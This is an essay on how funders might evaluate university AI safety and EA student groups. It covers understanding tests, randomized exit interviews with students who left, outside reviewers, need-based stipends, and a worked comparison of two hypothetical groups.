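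A student can do well on a quiz like this without having doubted anything in the course. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) describes people who skim the readings, defer to the discussion leader and end up believing the conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. It recommends checking whether participants can make strong arguments for or against what they have read, perhaps by asking someone to summarize the argument at the start of a session.

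A commenter on Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) suggested a similar check for the two Columbia fellows who had chosen AI safety without a background in AI. The commenter thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and would have looked at whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. That seems a better test than their background. Another commenter asked whether people must also study climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem.

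An ideological Turing test checks whether people can state an opponent's case so well that the opponent takes them for an ally. *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) treats this as a behavioural measure of open-mindedness. A funder could ask ten fellows who accept the case for AI safety, and ten students who reject it, to each write a paragraph against it. Judges who also reject it would then try to pick out the real sceptics. The fellows would pass if the judges did no better than chance.

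Recruiting the sceptics and judges might take several days for a single group. An organizer could also hand out a sheet of good objections the week before, and her fellows would memorize it as a script. That is one of the less harmful ways to game a measure, because the fellows would at least have read the objections.

There are also reasons not to give such tests too much weight. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* concedes that people may do useful work without their own view of why it matters. It adds that researchers disagree about so much that someone who seems to reason badly may just have different assumptions. A marker could easily mistake different assumptions for bad reasoning. *A quickly written model of epistemic health in EA groups* argues that group leaders already make a similar mistake when they choose members, because it is much easier to see what people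 conclude than how well they reason. A funder could reduce this risk by deleting the student's conclusion before anyone marks the answer.

### Judging arguments and projects

One person who runs an organization that supports groups uses a simpler measure, which is to go to a group's events, offer opinions, and notice whether the members' pushback is impressive or teaches that person something important. They think counting people who take jobs at particular organizations is too prescriptive and discourages members from forming their own views. But they would consider their work a failure if very few people went on to do anything ambitious and useful.

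A visit requires an evening and a train fare, but the result depends heavily on the visitor. An organizer can make sure her three best debaters come, and most visitors will be more impressed by objections they already half believe. Confident impressions of students have misled organizers before. The *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* describes a fellowship run jointly by organizers from Yale, McGill and Northeastern. When asked if they would recommend it, 87% of the fellows gave it 9 or 10 out of 10. The retrospective advised other groups to copy its selection criteria, but the organizers withdrew that advice after Yale's selection scores failed to predict who stayed engaged.

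A group with dull discussions may still be useful. A commenter on *A quickly written model of epistemic health in EA groups* thought much of a group's value lies in telling interested people about resources and opportunities, which even a leader who reasons poorly can do. A funder that judged groups only by the quality of their arguments would miss this value.

An assessor can judge a group by reading its members' written work. Banerjee wanted groups to run writing fellowships in which members work out for themselves which problems matter most. A commenter on Hawking's post suggested replacing some reading groups with working groups that check factual claims, including the movement's own. A student who found a mistake in a recommended reading would have a finding to show, whether or not she joined the movement.

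Some students don't want to do research projects. One commenter liked the idea but wouldn't have taken part as a student. Another had proposed similar projects to their group, but the time required and the "boringness" put members off. If a group's grant depended on projects, its organizer might drop the discussion course that most students prefer, or choose topics that look impressive and are unlikely to fail. Another commenter made that point about AI safety research, where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is useful. A chatbot can also write a convincing essay, so an assessor would need to talk to the student about it.

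### Asking the people who left

Hawking proposed giving pizza to students who had left the fellowship in exchange for their opinion of it. He wanted organizers to ask all of them, including those who had never seemed promising, because anyone who had a bad experience can put off a friend who would have been a good member.

Students who have left a group may be too polite to say much. A commenter passed on a technique from someone who had researched how to ask for criticism: guess the most likely complaint and mention it first. An interviewer might say that some students find the last few sessions pushy, and ask whether this group's were. The question could also suggest a complaint the student didn't have, so an interviewer who compares groups should use the same wording with each one.

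If the organizer chooses whom to interview, she can pick people who left but still get on with her. The funder should draw the names at random from the sign-up list and have someone from outside the group do the interviews. Even then, an organizer could avoid complaints by never challenging anyone, or by admitting only applicants who already agree. Interviews with people who left therefore work best alongside a test of what the remaining members understand.

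An unwanted interview request can itself feel like pressure, so the interviewer should write once, send one reminder and not invite anyone back. The evaluator also needs records, and Hawking objected to groups that kept them without asking. Kairos is piloting a database called Talent Commons, where people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs can see everything on their profile, add to it or opt out. A student group could likewise use its sign-up form to ask permission to keep records. Students whom the group has annoyed are probably the most likely to refuse, so an evaluation should report how many students refused.

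### Outside reviewers and very high counts

Hawking also suggested a separate organization to look for problems in community building, both in the strategies of funders such as CEA and in the activities of individual groups. A reviewer could sit in on a discussion, read the group's scripts and check what the group records about students. Hawking's rule of thumb was that a group should not do anything many people would find creepy if they knew about it. He advised organizers to ask a few friends outside the movement before trying anything new. A reviewer could apply his rule by showing the scripts and the retreat timetable to half a dozen students from other clubs.

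He wanted organizers to think about which kinds of people each activity might put off, starting with those whose skills the movement most lacked. He also recommended more events that present ideas without trying to persuade anyone, and warned against making friendship or respect depend on saying that AI safety matters. A reviewer would rarely see that kind of pressure at a meeting, but a former member might describe it.

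Reviewers have incentives too. A reviewer who needs the funder's next contract may go easy on a programme the funder likes, and one who built a reputation by finding harm may be too quick to find more. It would help a little to pay the same fee whatever the result and to publish the questions in advance.

Hawking thought respected people in the movement should coach and monitor organizers who produce many highly engaged members, instead of just praising them. That could catch both careless counting and hard selling. But if organizers learn that ten members trigger a review, some will report nine. A funder could avoid this by reviewing the groups with the highest counts along with a few chosen at random. The review must also be able to lead to more money or public credit for the group, because otherwise it would only penalize success.

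### What the money depends on

Banerjee proposed paying organizers according to financial need. If a survey showed that pay made organizers somewhat more committed, he would have cut the rate, for example to $15 an hour. If it showed little or no effect, he would have stopped paying them. By that reasoning, the moderate effect in Open Philanthropy's later surveys was a reason to lower pay, not to end most undergraduate stipends.

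CEA also thought it might make stipends opt-in or need-based. McCurdy later said that need was hard to track and that CEA had made them opt-in. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement suggested ways to identify need at American universities. A student could qualify if she received need-based financial aid, if her family's expected contribution under the federal aid formula was below a set amount, or if she gave up a paid campus job to organize. Her stipend would be no higher than the usual student wage. The third test is easier to game than the first two, which rely on existing paperwork, because a student could take a job for a month and then quit.

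Lower pay reduces what an organizer can lose. For ten hours a week over 30 weeks, $24 an hour comes to $7,200 and $15 comes to $4,500. But need-based pay goes to the students who can least afford to lose it. If they believe renewal depends on a count, they may feel more pressure than a well-off organizer on a higher rate. Funders should therefore guarantee a need-based stipend for the whole year, as long as the organizer does the work.

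A funder can use counts to compare courses and notice when a group needs help, or to decide who gets money. Organizers have more reason to be candid in the first case. CEA asked organizers what their semester would have looked like without its accelerator, and ten of the 20 who answered said it would have been the same or very similar. That was useful for CEA to know, but organizers would have had good reason not to say it if they thought their stipends were at stake.

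A funder that uses counts only to learn gives up an easy way to stop funding a bad group. It also has to convince organizers that the counts won't affect their funding, which is difficult if the same person reads the figures and approves the grants. The funder could have someone else collect the figures and pass on only combined totals across all groups, or it could promise to respond to a low count by visiting the group rather than cutting its funding.

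Using several measures makes each one less tempting to inflate, but adding them into one score lets a group offset a bad result on one with a good result on another. If each engaged member earns a point and each complaint costs half a point, an organizer who gains three members by driving away four people, all of whom complain, still comes out a point ahead. Setting a minimum for each measure prevents this. But a complaint from one bitter person who left could put a small group below the minimum, so funders should look more closely at a group that falls short instead of automatically refusing it.

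Waiting two years to measure results also helps, because an organizer then gets no credit for talking a student into an unsuitable career he has since quit. But by then the organizer has probably graduated, and her successors will get the reward or the blame for students they never met. The funder also has to make at least one more funding decision before it knows the result. Delayed results are more useful for deciding which kinds of group to support than for motivating individual organizers.

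### A group with five engaged members and a group with nine

In a hypothetical group, 60 students start a fellowship, 40 finish it, and the organizer counts five of them as highly engaged. Another 11 still come to events at the end of the year. The other 44 have stopped coming. Of these, 20 dropped out of the fellowship and 24 finished it. At the start of the year, the funder told the organizer what it would check and which results could change its decision.

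In May, an outsider picks 22 of the 44 leavers at random, 10 from the dropouts and 12 from those who finished, and offers each $25 for a short call. The interviewer asks why they left, what happened if they raised an objection, and whether anyone pressed them about their career or kept writing to them after they asked to be left alone. Leaving because they were too busy or disagreed with the group doesn't count against it. Two readers who don't know which group they are reading about decide whether each account describes pressure or an objection that the organizers dismissed.

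The five highly engaged members and ten other students who finished the course then take a 30-minute written test without notes. They explain in their own words why they think one problem is the most important, give the best objection to that choice, and describe what would change their minds. Each answer earns up to two points, and students need four out of six to pass. The test includes the ten other students to check whether the organizer taught everyone or only her favourites.

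Two years later, the evaluator looks up everyone who started the course and gave permission, and asks those in relevant work or study what they would probably have done without the group. Looking up only the five engaged members would miss a sceptic who left in the third week and later took up the work anyway. The evaluation has no comparison group, so these answers give only a rough idea of how much credit the student group deserves.

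Evaluating one group this way would take about 48 hours: 22 for the interviews, eight for marking, ten for the follow-up, and eight for organizing and writing. At $40 an hour, with the payments to leavers, it would cost around $2,500, which is more than some groups ask for in a year. CEA spent about 0.3 of a full-time job on monitoring and evaluation in the year to autumn 2024, or roughly 500 hours. That is enough time for ten such evaluations, but CEA's main mentoring programme accepted 66 groups that autumn, and evaluating them all would take nearly two full-time staff for a year.

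Now imagine a second group with the same number of students starting, finishing and leaving, but with nine highly engaged members.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Started, finished | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Highly engaged members | 5 | 9 |
| Engaged members who passed the test | 4 | 3 |
| Other finishers who passed, out of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Leavers interviewed, out of 22 chosen | 18 | 18 |
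| Leavers who described pressure or ignored objections | 3 | 10 |
| In relevant work or study after two years, out of 60 | 7 | 4 |

Each person in the sample represents two who left. If the four in each group who didn't answer had no complaints, the first group treated about six people badly and the second about 20. If they all had complaints, the figures are 14 and 28. Because the sample was drawn by chance, any of these figures could be off by another five to seven people. The second group very probably did worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

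That gap alone would not put the second group behind. It has four more engaged members but mistreated about 14 more people. If all members were equally valuable, each of those 14 would have needed a 29% chance of becoming a member to cancel out the group's lead, and few students who try a course have a chance that high.

The test matters more. If a member who passed is worth 1 and a member who failed is worth *v*, the first group's members are worth 4 + *v* and the second's 3 + 6*v*, so the first group is ahead when *v* is less than 0.2. If the 14 extra people each had a 5% chance of becoming a member who would pass, the second group also lost an expected 0.7 of a passing member, and the threshold rises to 0.34.

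So the second group comes out worse if a member who can't explain her own choice is worth less than about a third of one who can. A funder might reasonably doubt that she is worth so little, since some people do useful work without being able to defend their reasons for it. After a few years, the funder could compare what members who passed the test and members who failed it went on to do across all its groups. If it found no difference, it should drop the test.

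After the first year, the funder would keep paying for both groups' rooms and food. It would also fund the retreat the first group had asked for. The second group would get no increase, but it would get an experienced mentor and another round of interviews with students who had left, held the following spring. If more than a quarter of those interviewed still described pressure, the funder would stop paying for the group's recruitment and retreats. It would stop the money at once after a confirmed serious case, such as an organizer telling a student to drop her friends outside the group.

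If eight of the second group's nine members had passed and only three of its leavers had complained, that group should get the retreat first instead. The reported counts of five and nine would not change either grant by themselves, nor would a rise in completions from 40 to 50.

The funder would give little weight to the two-year follow-up of a single year's students, since luck could easily explain a difference between seven people and four. But it should stop supporting the first group, however well its members had argued, if almost nobody from three successive years was in relevant work or study, or if those who were said they would have done the same without the group.
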